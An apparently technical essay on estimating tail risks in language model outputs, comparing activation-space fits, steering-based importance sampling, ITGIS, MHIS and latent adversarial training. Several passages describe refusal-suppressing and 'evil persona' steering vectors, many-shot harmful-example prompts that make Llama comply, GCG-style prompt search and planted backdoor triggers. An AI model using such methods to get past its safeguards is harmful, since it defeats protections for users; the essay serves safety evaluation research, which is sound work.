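A map is surjective if every point of the output space has a preimage. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the usual transformer blocks are surjective if one can choose the input vectors freely. Such a block combines steps of the form x + f(LayerNorm(x)). LayerNorm's output is bounded, so f's output is bounded too. To reach a target y, one needs an x that satisfies

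x = y − f(LayerNorm(x)).

The right-hand side always stays within a fixed distance of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the result by finding input vectors from which GPT-2's last layer decodes a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The result doesn't apply to text inputs, because a user can supply only vectors from the finite list of token embeddings.

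Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a negative result for text. (Anqi Liu is also a co-author of GA-AMLS.) They study steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to stop it refusing harmful requests. They consider three kinds of steering vector:

- If the vector comes at random from a distribution with a density, the steered activation matches no prompt's activation, with probability one.
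- The same is true if the vector is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, which is how people usually compute it. Each set needs at least two prompts, and the prompts must vary in length and in the tokens at each position.
- If someone chooses the vector to force a match at one position, the activations differ again at the next position, with probability one.

In the random case, at a single position, only countably many vectors lead from one activation to another prompt's activation, so a vector drawn from a density misses all of them with probability 1. For the other two cases, Mishra and colleagues reuse the argument about real-analytic functions. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports a related positive result, that steering one token with a suitable vector exactly reproduces a prompt's effect on the output of an attention layer. This requires the other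 activations to stay fixed, so the match may not hold through a full forward pass.

### Looking for the missing prompts

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small chat models (Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each, and Qwen 2.5, with half a billion). They used one steering vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

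In one test, Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on the steered activations. SipIt had recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, where the correct token's distance was close to zero at every position. With steered activations it failed at the first token, for every model and prompt, because no token's activation came close to the steered one. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to that prompt as it would without steering.

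This test is weaker than it looks. At the first position, a real activation can take only one value per vocabulary token, so there are at most a few hundred thousand real activations that a shifted vector could match. At the last position of a long prompt, there are astronomically many possible real activations.

In the other test, Mishra and colleagues lengthened the prompt by putting 1 to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. They then measured the distance between the resulting activations and the steered ones at matching positions. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model began to comply, as it does under steering, but the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as examples were added. The increase was more gradual in the other two models. The long prompts therefore led to similar behaviour through different activations, so text may enter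 a failure region far from where artificial activations enter it.

Neither test shows how close a real activation can come, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question open. Steered activations are also an imperfect substitute for sampled ones. Steering adds the same vector at every position, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that popular steering methods don't reproduce what prompts do to activations. Methods that adjust the strength for each token come closer. GA-AMLS instead draws a single vector from a distribution fitted to real activations. Parulekar and Liu expect this fit to keep the samples near real activations, but they call it a partial remedy and recommend checking estimates against real inputs.

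### Why an exact preimage is too much to ask

If a Gaussian or Student-t distribution is fitted to activations, then with probability one, no real input produces a sample drawn from it. This is because the set of real activations is finite, and any continuous distribution gives a finite set probability zero. The argument holds however well the distribution fits, and it doesn't require a theorem about steering.

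For example, suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ to each coordinate of every real whitened activation. The new distribution is continuous, so its samples almost surely have no preimage. Only activations within a few millionths of the failure region's boundary are likely to cross it, so the failure probability should barely change. If we also move every activation ten units towards the failure region, the samples still have no preimage, but the estimated failure probability becomes useless.

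Even with rounding, requiring an exact match to a real input's activation would rule out almost every vector. With 16 bits per coordinate, a 512-dimensional vector has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible bit patterns, while there are fewer than 10¹⁶⁰ token sequences of the benchmark's lengths. QLD does produce some real activations, because 65,536 of its 4.3 billion pairs (one in 65,536) rejoin two parts of the same input.

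What matters is how often real inputs land in the parts of the failure region where the samples are. Let P be the induced distribution and Q the fitted one, and divide the failure region F into small cells B₁, B₂, and so on. Then

P(F)/Q(F) = Σⱼ [Q(Bⱼ)/Q(F)] × [P(Bⱼ)/Q(Bⱼ)].

The first factor is the share of sampled failures that fall in cell j. The second is the ratio of how often real inputs land in that cell to how often fitted samples do. If half the sampled failures lie in cells that no real input reaches, the estimate is twice as high as it should be, unless real inputs land in the other cells more often than fitted samples do.

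One could check this for the more common target tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁵ appears about 43,000 times in the benchmark's 2³² reference inputs. One could save the activations of those inputs and compare them with GA-AMLS's final samples to see whether the two groups occupy the same part of the failure region. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ would provide only about four real failures to compare.

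### Counting the inputs

The benchmark's hex distribution is a good test of whether there are so many texts that some must lie near any plausible activation. If we count only the 16 single-digit tokens after one fixed opening token, the distribution has 16³² ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs of 33 tokens. Longer hexadecimal tokens raise the number, but it can't exceed 48,262³³ ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵⁴.

Even these numbers are small for a space of 512 dimensions. If 3.4 × 10³⁸ activations were independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the nearest one to a typical point would be about 21 units away, hardly closer than the origin, which is 22.6 units away. With 3.6 × 10¹⁵⁴ draws, the nearest would be about 11.5 units away. Real activations may vary mainly in fewer directions, which would bring them closer to each other but leave more of the space empty.

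However, a real failure doesn't have to resemble a sampled one in all 512 directions. If the boundary is flat, only the coordinate perpendicular to it matters. Even then, a large number of inputs doesn't guarantee failures. Suppose each of 32 random hexadecimal digits adds 1/√32 to this coordinate if it is between 0 and 7, and subtracts 1/√32 otherwise. The coordinate then has mean 0, variance 1 and a roughly bell-shaped histogram.

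| Threshold | True probability of exceeding it | Gaussian probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The coordinate can't exceed √32 ≈ 5.7, so none of the inputs fail at a threshold of 6, although the Gaussian fit implies that about 3 × 10²⁹ of them do.

### When no search can succeed

If sampled activations suggest that a failure is possible, being unable to find a text that causes it is not a good reason to reject the estimate. Wu and Hilton's example of a model that computes SHA-256 shows why. A hash has 256 bits, so finding an input with one particular hash by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ attempts, while treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A search would fail whether or not a suitable input existed, so its failure is not evidence against the estimate.

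Suppose the inputs in this example are the 16³² = 2¹²⁸ strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, all equally likely. There are far fewer inputs than possible hashes, so the chance that any of them gives the chosen hash is only about 2⁻¹²⁸. The true probability that a random input gives that hash is therefore almost certainly zero, and if it isn't, it is at least 2⁻¹²⁸. The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is right as an average over all hashes, which is the best one can do without searching the inputs.

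This problem disappears at the benchmark's probabilities. Suppose failure instead means that the hash begins with 30 zeros, which has probability 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. About 2⁹⁸ of the inputs should then fail, and random variation would change that number by about one part in 2⁴⁹. If a language model scattered its inputs as randomly as a hash function does, the discreteness of text would cause no noticeable error.

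But there is no reason to think that a language model behaves like a hash function. The designers of SHA-256 worked to remove any exploitable pattern between inputs and outputs, whereas training a language model creates such patterns. The hash example shows that a search that finds no failing input isn't enough to reject an estimate, but it doesn't support a Gaussian or Student-t fit. Finding a failing input wouldn't confirm the estimate either. If all 2¹²⁸ inputs are equally likely, one failure proves only that the failure probability is at least 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

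### Training without an input

Whether an activation has a preimage matters less if the aim is to fix a model than if it is to measure one. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, search for harmful changes to the activations instead. If f is the part of the network before the cut and g the part after it, they choose the weights θ to solve

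min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ),

where L is the loss, yᵢ is the correct output for input xᵢ, and δᵢ is a change of size at most ε. The model therefore learns to give the right output even when its activations are somewhat wrong. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also describes a targeted version, which looks for changes that produce particular harmful behaviours.

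This procedure doesn't require that any text produce f(xᵢ) + δᵢ. Training against an impossible activation may waste effort or harm ordinary performance, but it doesn't add a false number to a risk assessment. Casper and colleagues consider impossible activations an advantage, because training on a wider set of failures may cover some that developers haven't found. They still limit each activation to the range of values observed in the current batch, to avoid irrelevant parts of the space.

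The method can also address hidden triggers, which the estimators miss when no sampled input contains one. Casper and colleagues changed the activations at layer 3 of a 24-layer text classifier. The response to a trigger could arise in the remaining 21 layers, so a change at layer 3 might set it off without the trigger. GA-AMLS and QLD work after the last layer, where a change can only affect how the model turns the final activation into logits.

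To test this, Casper and colleagues planted triggers in several models and then trained the models further on clean data. They scored each method by the area under its curve of ordinary accuracy against robustness. For an image classifier, this area improved 68% more than with ordinary adversarial training, both for new kinds of attack and for patch triggers. It improved only 1.5% more for triggers that were natural features of the image, and about 1% more in the text classifier. In some configurations, both kinds of training made a language model more susceptible to its trigger.

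Failures in activation space can still help predict failures on text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of attacks on activations and weights predicts the success of new text-based attacks, but tends to overestimate it. The overestimate can be very large. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 572 harmful requests, using a simple attack that makes the reply begin with "Here". Latent adversarial training reduced this attack's success rate from 93% to 0%, but reduced that of activation steering only from 99% to 91%.

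## Can importance sampling correct for the wrong distribution?

Importance sampling deliberately draws from the wrong distribution and corrects for this by weighting the samples. Such weights can't correct for a Gaussian or Student-t fit to the activations, because nobody can compute the true probability of a sampled activation. The true probability of a text is often easy to compute, so several methods use gradients or activations only to decide which texts to sample.

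### Sampling around the design point

The classical version moves the centre of the standard Gaussian to the design point, u* = βα, and leaves its covariance alone. In their work on surrogates, Liu and colleagues describe this as the usual step after a first-order analysis. With N draws uᵢ from the shifted Gaussian, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(uᵢ) ≤ 0] exp(β²/2 − βα·uᵢ),

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The exponential is the weight, the original density at uᵢ divided by the shifted one. It depends only on the coordinate along α, so the other 511 dimensions don't make the weights more variable.

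Suppose the failure region is a half-space with β = 5, which has probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. About half of the shifted draws fail. The average square of a term in the sum is e^(β²)Φ(−2β), so a relative error of 10% takes

N = [e²⁵Φ(−10)/Φ(−5)² − 1]/0.1² ≈ 570

samples. Plain sampling would take about 3.5 × 10⁸. The number barely grows as failures get rarer. It is about 480 for a probability of 10⁻⁵ and 690 for 10⁻⁹, while plain sampling goes from ten million to a hundred billion.

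The method also removes the error that corners cause in the first-order estimate. In the earlier example where the target wins when u₁ ≥ 4 and u₂ ≥ 3, Φ(−β) is 6.7 times too high. Sampling around the point (4, 3) gives the exact Gaussian probability on average, and about 2,300 samples bring the relative error down to 10%. Many competitors require even more samples, because fewer of the shifted draws land where the target wins. Four perpendicular boundaries, each 2.5 from the origin, require about 22,000. When the activations are taken after the last layer, checking a sample takes little compute because it requires only the unembedding.

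### The weights an activation would need

All of this applies to the Gaussian probability. Suppose the real activations follow a Student-t distribution along α, as in an earlier example, and the true probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Sampling from the shifted Gaussian still estimates the Gaussian probability, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, to within about 10% with 570 samples and 0.24% with a million. Both estimates are about 400 times too low, but the second looks more trustworthy because its sampling error is smaller.

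The error comes from the weights, which have the Gaussian density in the numerator. If the true distribution were this Student-t, its density could replace the Gaussian one, with a sampling distribution whose tails are at least as heavy. But the numerator should be the induced probability of the sampled activation. A draw from a continuous distribution almost surely matches no real input's activation, so its correct weight is zero. Importance sampling also requires every possible failure to have a positive chance of being sampled, which no continuous distribution provides here. So no weights can correct the estimate exactly.

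An approximate correction would require knowing how often real activations land in each part of the failure region, which is as hard to estimate as the original probability.

If different texts always give different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved under their assumptions, then a real activation has the same probability as the text that produced it. Anyone who knows the text can easily find the correct probability by looking up the text's probability under D. It therefore makes sense to sample and weight texts instead of activations.

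### ITGIS

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token according to how much the token seems to raise the target's logit. ARC defines it for inputs x = (x₁, …, x_k) whose tokens are independent, so that the probability p(x) is a product p₁(x₁)⋯p_k(x_k). The new distribution q is also a product, with factors

qᵢ(v) = pᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/T)/Zᵢ.

Here v is a token, Zᵢ makes the probabilities at position i add up to 1, and T is a temperature. A low temperature concentrates q on the highest-scoring tokens, and a very high one makes q close to D. For a given set of scores, this form of q best trades off a high average score against closeness to D.

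The score sᵢ(v) is the gradient-based linear estimate of how much placing token v at position i would change the target logit, averaged over texts from q. This definition is circular because q depends on the scores, so in practice one has to compute both iteratively by sampling from the current q, averaging the gradients and updating the scores.

The algorithm then runs the unmodified model on texts from q. A text that produces the target token counts with weight

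p(x)/q(x) = Πᵢ Zᵢ exp(−sᵢ(xᵢ)/T),

and every other text counts as zero. On average this gives the right answer, because the sum over all failing texts of q(x) × p(x)/q(x) is the sum of p(x), the true probability. The scores can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate. They affect only how many texts it takes.

The earlier trigger consists of two particular tokens at two particular positions, each with probability 1/1,000. If the scores raise each probability to 1/10, one text in a hundred fails, and each failure has a weight of (1/100)² = 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the failure rate by this weight gives 10⁻⁶, the true probability. Estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes 9,900 texts, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

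### MHIS

ITGIS gives each token a score that ignores the tokens around it. ARC's example of where this fails is a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. No token is then good or bad by itself. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole text by its actual target logit M_t(x):

q(x) = p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T)/C.

There is no direct way to draw from this distribution, so MHIS takes a random walk through texts. Each step has three parts:

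1. Pick a position at random and compute the gradient of the target logit with respect to the token there.
2. Propose a replacement token, choosing with higher probability those that the gradient favours.
3. Run the model on the new text x′ and accept it with probability min(1, q(x′)φ(x|x′)/(q(x)φ(x′|x))), where φ(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise keep x.

The proposal comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. The acceptance rule corrects for the proposal's bias toward some texts, so after enough steps the walk visits texts in proportion to q. The unknown constant C cancels in the acceptance ratio.

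The normalizing constant C doesn't cancel in the weights, p(x)/q(x) = C exp(−M_t(x)/T). C is the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) over texts from D, so it can be estimated from ordinary samples. It can also be estimated from the walk, because the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) under q is 1/C. MHIS is unbiased in a weaker sense than ITGIS, because the walk has to run until its samples no longer depend on its starting point, and an error in C multiplies the whole estimate.

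Parulekar and Liu point out that both methods need a formula for the probability of an input. The benchmark has one because its tokens are independent, but with a log of real user requests, one can draw requests and can't calculate the probability of a new one. ARC suggests letting a generative model define D, which would give every text a probability, but the answer would then describe that model's texts rather than the users'.

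### When the search finds no failing text

ITGIS and MHIS rely on the gradient to find a failing text, and they return zero if they don't find one. In the two-token example, suppose that neither token affects the logit without the other. Ordinary texts almost never contain either token, so the gradients from those texts carry no information about the pair, and q stays close to D. The search is then no more likely than plain sampling to find the pair.

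The problem seems to get worse with model size. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to speed up MHIS with a quick gradient-based test that discards poor proposals before the model runs on them. This reduced the running time by 16.4% on the benchmark's 1-layer model, with similar accuracy. On the larger GPT-2, both the original and the faster version gave estimates far from the truth, mostly too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that the random walk rarely reached a failing text within its limit of 2¹⁶ model calls.

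When the search succeeds, the result gives a lower confidence limit on the true probability, which the activation-based estimators can't guarantee. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs, because otherwise its average would exceed the true probability. So if ITGIS returns 10⁻⁶, the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence, however poor the scores were. The result gives no similar upper limit, which someone worried about a catastrophic output needs more. An estimate of zero, for example, is compatible with a true probability of 10⁻⁶.

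### Steering a model and reweighting its responses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) combine changes to activations with exact importance weights, but for a different source of randomness, the sampling of the model's response. They fix a prompt and estimate how often the model gives a harmful response, as judged by a second model, when it samples each token from its predicted probabilities.

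They obtain their sampling distribution by weakening the model's tendency to refuse. The difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a unit vector r, the refusal direction. During generation, they replace every activation a by

a − λ(r·a)r, with λ between 0 and 1,

at all layers and positions. The steered model gives harmful responses more often. Each harmful response x then counts with weight p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the steered one. Both are products of next-token probabilities, which the two models compute anyway.

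Importance sampling can still work when no prompt could produce the steered activations. The activations affect which response the steered model writes, but the response consists of ordinary tokens, so the original model could also have written it. The weight is the ratio of the response's probability under the original model to its probability under the steered model. A badly chosen steering vector makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the steered model can still produce every response that the original can.

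Importance sampling is difficult for long responses because the weight is a product over all tokens. Suppose each token adds an independent contribution with variance 0.09 to the logarithm of the weight. After 100 tokens the variance is 9, and if the logarithm is roughly Gaussian, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of samples by a factor of about e⁹ ≈ 8,100. To limit this, Angell and colleagues switch to the original model after a certain number of tokens, after which the weight no longer changes. Switching after ten tokens in this example would reduce the effective sample size by a factor of only 2.5. They also mix the two models' next-token probabilities. If the original model has a share of α_mix in the mixture, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α_mix.

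They choose λ, the handover point, and the mixing share jointly on a tenth of the prompts, then use the same setting for all of them. The theoretical optimum would be to sample only harmful responses, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every sample would then have the same weight, so one would be enough, but constructing this distribution requires already knowing the probability being estimated. Their procedure picks the setting whose distribution is closest to this optimum.

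The tests covered five models with between one and about 14 billion parameters (two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4) and used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Importance sampling generally gave results that agreed with plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The saving is far smaller than in the half-space example, partly because the events are much more common.

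The comparison is weak for the rarest responses. Angell and colleagues take the reference values from 10,000 plain samples per prompt and leave out prompts whose samples contained no harmful response. A harmful response with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵ would appear in about 18% of such sets of 10,000, and the reference value would then be 10⁻⁴ or more, at least five times the true probability. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check with 10,000 samples.

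Liu and colleagues, who developed the weighted-ensemble method described earlier, tested their own version of this estimator and found it much less accurate. The first test estimated the probability of a toxic continuation of a children's story, which was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ under a small story-writing model. With 14,336 samples per run, the average estimate was 35% too high, which is within the noise. The standard deviation between runs was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from plain sampling with the same budget. Steering did find the event, since only 11% of runs gave an estimate of zero, compared with an expected 84% for plain sampling, but a few very large weights seem to have cancelled the benefit.

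On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the errors were 31%, 44% and 129% for three kinds of harmful response. I would not read too much into these errors. The method is supposed to make harmful responses more common, but two of the three kinds, which had probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, occurred less often under the sampling distribution than under the original model. The method was evidently not set up well for those prompts.

 

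Likelihoods also make other sampling schemes possible. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample responses in proportion to p(x) exp(−λφ(x)), where φ is a measured property such as reading difficulty. This is the same form as MHIS, applied to outputs. They cut an existing response at some point, regenerate the rest, and accept or reject the result. The model's probability p(x) cancels from the weights, leaving one unknown constant for each value of λ. They estimate these constants together from samples at several values of λ.

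### Why steering doesn't carry over to random inputs

In the benchmark, only the input is random, and the question is which inputs produce the target token without steering. Steering changes the model's output for a given input but generates no new input, so there is nothing to reweight.

Estimating the risk for each prompt separately doesn't avoid the problem either. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, and found that harmless-looking changes could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability went from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19. Suppose one wording in 10,000 has a probability of 0.19 and the others 10⁻⁶. The average is then 2 × 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from the one bad wording, which a sample of 1,000 wordings would miss nine times out of ten.

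Steering could help if a language model also wrote the prompts. One could steer the writing model towards prompts that cause failures, run the unaltered tested model on them, and weight each prompt by its probability under the unsteered writing model divided by its probability under the steered one. Angell and colleagues suggest, as future work, building a model of ordinary users to estimate how often failures occur, but they don't propose steering it.

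### Letting the design point guide a search over text

For the benchmark, one could combine the design point with the text-based methods. ITGIS and MHIS are guided only by the target's logit, so they may favour texts that raise a competitor's logit more than the target's. The design point's direction α accounts for the competitors, since every failing activation after the final LayerNorm satisfies α·u ≥ β.

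Let u(x) be the whitened activation of text x, and sample texts from

q(x) = p(x) exp(βα·u(x))/C.

If the activations were exactly Gaussian, those of the sampled texts would follow the Gaussian centred on the design point, and C would equal e^(β²/2). The weight C exp(−βα·u(x)) would then match the one in the classical formula. If the Gaussian fit is inaccurate, the method will need more samples, but the weights will still be correct and the answer unbiased, as long as one estimates C instead of assuming its Gaussian value.

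The random walk from MHIS could draw these texts if βα·u(x) replaced M_t(x)/T. Ordinary samples would not be enough to estimate the constant C, because for β = 5, C depends mostly on texts with α·u near 5, which are too rare. One could instead raise the multiplier of α·u from 0 to β in small steps and estimate the ratio of successive constants, much as Dorman and colleagues combine several values of λ. It would be simpler to keep ITGIS and replace the gradient of the target logit with that of α·u, because the ITGIS distribution is a product over positions and so has no unknown constant.

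Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it could go wrong in several ways. There may be no text that moves the activation far enough along α. In the earlier example with 32 hexadecimal digits, the coordinate could never exceed 5.7, so zero would be the right answer for a threshold of 6, but a walk that got stuck would also return zero. A large α·u is necessary for failure but not sufficient, so the walk might collect texts on which some competitor still wins.

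The samples from q might also include only one kind of failing text. Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶, with 90% of it from texts of kind A and 10% from kind B. Suppose also that half the texts from q are failures of kind B, but only one in ten million is a failure of kind A. In more than 99% of runs with 65,536 texts, kind A never appears, and the estimate is close to 10⁻⁷ with a misleadingly small error bar. In the remaining runs, a single text of kind A pushes the estimate to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. These rare overestimates make the average over all runs correct, even though almost every run underestimates the probability by a factor of about ten.

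Liu and colleagues observed a milder version of this. They set up the steered estimator for one definition of a toxic story and reused its samples for a broader definition. The estimate was off by 3% for the original definition, but it was 58% too low for the broader one because the samples contained too few of the newly included stories.

The benefit might be small even if nothing goes wrong. The closest tested method is Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble, which uses activations to allocate samples and true probabilities to weight them. On the toxic story with probability 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, grouping unfinished responses by their average activation at layer 4, and later by their toxicity score, needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping them at random needed more than five times as many. Activations were a useful guide there, but fitting the benchmark's rarest tokens within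 its budget would require a gain of about a million, not two.

One safeguard that takes little compute is to draw a tenth of the texts from D and compute the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, so the method never needs more than ten times as many samples as plain sampling. This limits the damage from a bad direction, but it doesn't help find a trigger that doesn't show up in the gradients or the stored activations.

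## Would a better model of the activation distribution close the gap?

Importance weights can't repair a poorly fitted activation distribution, so the alternative is to fit a better one. One way is to learn the distribution's shape from a large sample of activations, and another is to calculate it from the network's weights and the known distribution of inputs.

### How engineers reach standard normal space

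Engineers often have inputs that are neither Gaussian nor independent. The Rosenblatt transformation deals with any continuous joint distribution, one coordinate at a time. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, define it as

u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁)), u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂(x₂ | x₁)), …, u_d = Φ⁻¹(F_d(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})),

where each F after the first is a cumulative distribution function that depends on the values of the earlier coordinates. The result is exactly standard normal, but computing it requires every one of these conditional distributions. For a 512-dimensional activation, the last is the distribution of one number given the other 511, and no sample contains enough similar activations to estimate that directly. Strictly speaking, the transformation doesn't even exist for activations, because real inputs produce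 only finitely many of them. If no two texts share a first coordinate, that coordinate already determines the other 511.

The Nataf transformation needs only each coordinate's distribution and the covariance matrix. It converts each coordinate separately, zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)), and assumes that the z's are jointly Gaussian. It chooses their covariance matrix to reproduce the covariances of the original inputs, then applies a linear step to make them independent. Ehre and colleagues note that the transformation doesn't capture higher-order dependence. It would not change the earlier pair z and sz, where s is a random sign, so a Gaussian estimate of the tail probability of their sum would still be far too low.

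The engineering package described in *Open TURNS* (2015) uses the Nataf transformation when the dependence between variables is Gaussian in form, a generalised version when it is elliptical, and the Rosenblatt transformation in all other cases. *Deep Inverse Rosenblatt Transport for Structural Reliability Analysis* (2025) inverts the Rosenblatt transformation to turn independent uniform variables into samples from a given density. In these applications the engineer supplies the joint distribution, whereas for activations we have only a sample.

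### Learning the map from samples

A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns an invertible map T from standard Gaussian vectors u to data x = T(u). *Prior normalization for certified likelihood-informed subspace detection of Bayesian inverse problems* (2022) lists flows alongside the Rosenblatt and Nataf transformations, with the difference that a flow has to estimate the density from samples. Because T is invertible, the fitted density has a formula,

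log q(x) = log φ_d(T⁻¹(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where φ_d is the standard Gaussian density in d dimensions and J is the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹. Training adjusts T to make the observed data as likely as possible.

Flow matching, which *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes as a way to avoid the expensive simulations in that training, learns the map in small steps. It mixes a real activation a with Gaussian noise ε to get (1 − t)a + tε, and trains a network to predict ε − a from the mixture and t. To generate a new activation, one starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction back to t = 0. (This differs from the flow in Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Steering Vector*, which turns unsteered activations into steered ones and doesn't model their density.)

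With a learned map, the limit-state function becomes g(T(u)), and u is exactly standard normal by construction, so every reliability method can run in the usual coordinates. A flow could also replace the Student-t distribution in GA-AMLS, whose sampler needs only a density and its gradient. But although the failure region after the final LayerNorm is convex in activation space, a curved map T generally makes it non-convex in u. A design-point search could then get stuck at a local minimum, and Φ(−β) would no longer be an upper bound on the failure probability, even under the fitted distribution.

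Flows are also known to model heavy tails poorly. Many are built from Lipschitz maps, which never stretch distances by more than some fixed factor. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves that a Lipschitz map can't turn a distribution into one with heavier tails, so it can't turn a Gaussian into a Student-t. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) solves this by adding a final, non-Lipschitz step with adjustable tails. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) instead compresses the data with sign(x)·log(1 + |x|) before training and reverses the compression afterwards. In tests with up to 100 dimensions, this beat specialised methods on measures such as the average of the worst 1% of values.

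The theorem is less of an obstacle for activations because it concerns infinite tails, and a finite set of activations has a largest value. At a finite distance, a Lipschitz map can make extreme values much more common. A coordinate with median zero can exceed 6 with probability up to Φ(−6/L), where L is the map's Lipschitz constant. For L = 2 this is 1.3 × 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁹ under a standard normal. A standard flow could therefore represent the right probability over the benchmark's range, but training gives it almost no information about that probability.

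### A diffusion model of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the activation distribution called a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). They used flow matching on one billion residual-stream activations, taken from a middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text. The largest GLP has about 3.4 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on a single graphics processor.

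They compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones by the Fréchet distance,

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set. The floor in the table is the distance between two sets of real activations, which isn't zero because the samples are finite. The last column is for a sparse autoencoder, which approximates real activations as sums of a few learned directions and so has an easier task than generating new ones.

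| Language model | Floor | GLP | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The GLP also improved steering. A strong steering vector can push activations so far from normal that the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. Luo and colleagues mixed the steered activation with an equal share of noise, then used the GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps. A language model judge rated the resulting text as more fluent than text steered without the GLP that expressed the intended concept equally strongly.

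These are good results for typical activations, but they are weak evidence about the tails. The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, so a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance should score close to the floor, better than the GLP. Yet Parulekar and Liu found that Gaussian fits badly underestimated the probabilities of nearly all the hex tokens they tested. As a second example, suppose a generator is perfect except that it puts one activation in a million into a failure region 30 units from the mean in whitened space. The Fréchet distance would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷, far too small to measure with 50,000 samples, but the generator's estimate for a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ could be a thousand times too high.

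Better steering doesn't show that the GLP models the tails correctly either. The GLP makes an unusual activation more typical, which helps when the unusual part comes from a crude intervention. In a risk estimate, the unusual part may be the failure itself, so making the activation more typical could remove the failure being estimated.

A billion training examples would also include very few rare events. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear once on average, and with probability 37% it would not appear at all. Many activations come from the same document, so they aren't independent, and the effective sample is smaller than a billion. Anyone who can run a billion independent inputs can also count failures directly, which measures a probability of 10⁻⁷ to within 10%. A generative model would be useful only for smaller probabilities, where it has to extrapolate. More training on the same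 data wouldn't necessarily help, because the training loss is an average, and one activation in a billion barely affects it.

The existing GLP couldn't serve as the random input in any case. It models one token position at a time in the middle of the network, but the later layers depend on all positions together. A model of the last layer's activations would avoid this problem.

### Computing the distribution from the weights

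Sampling can miss a failure that is evident from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. In the example, a separate feature inside the network controls each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. Assuming the features are independent, one could estimate the probability of catastrophe as (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰ without finding a catastrophic input.

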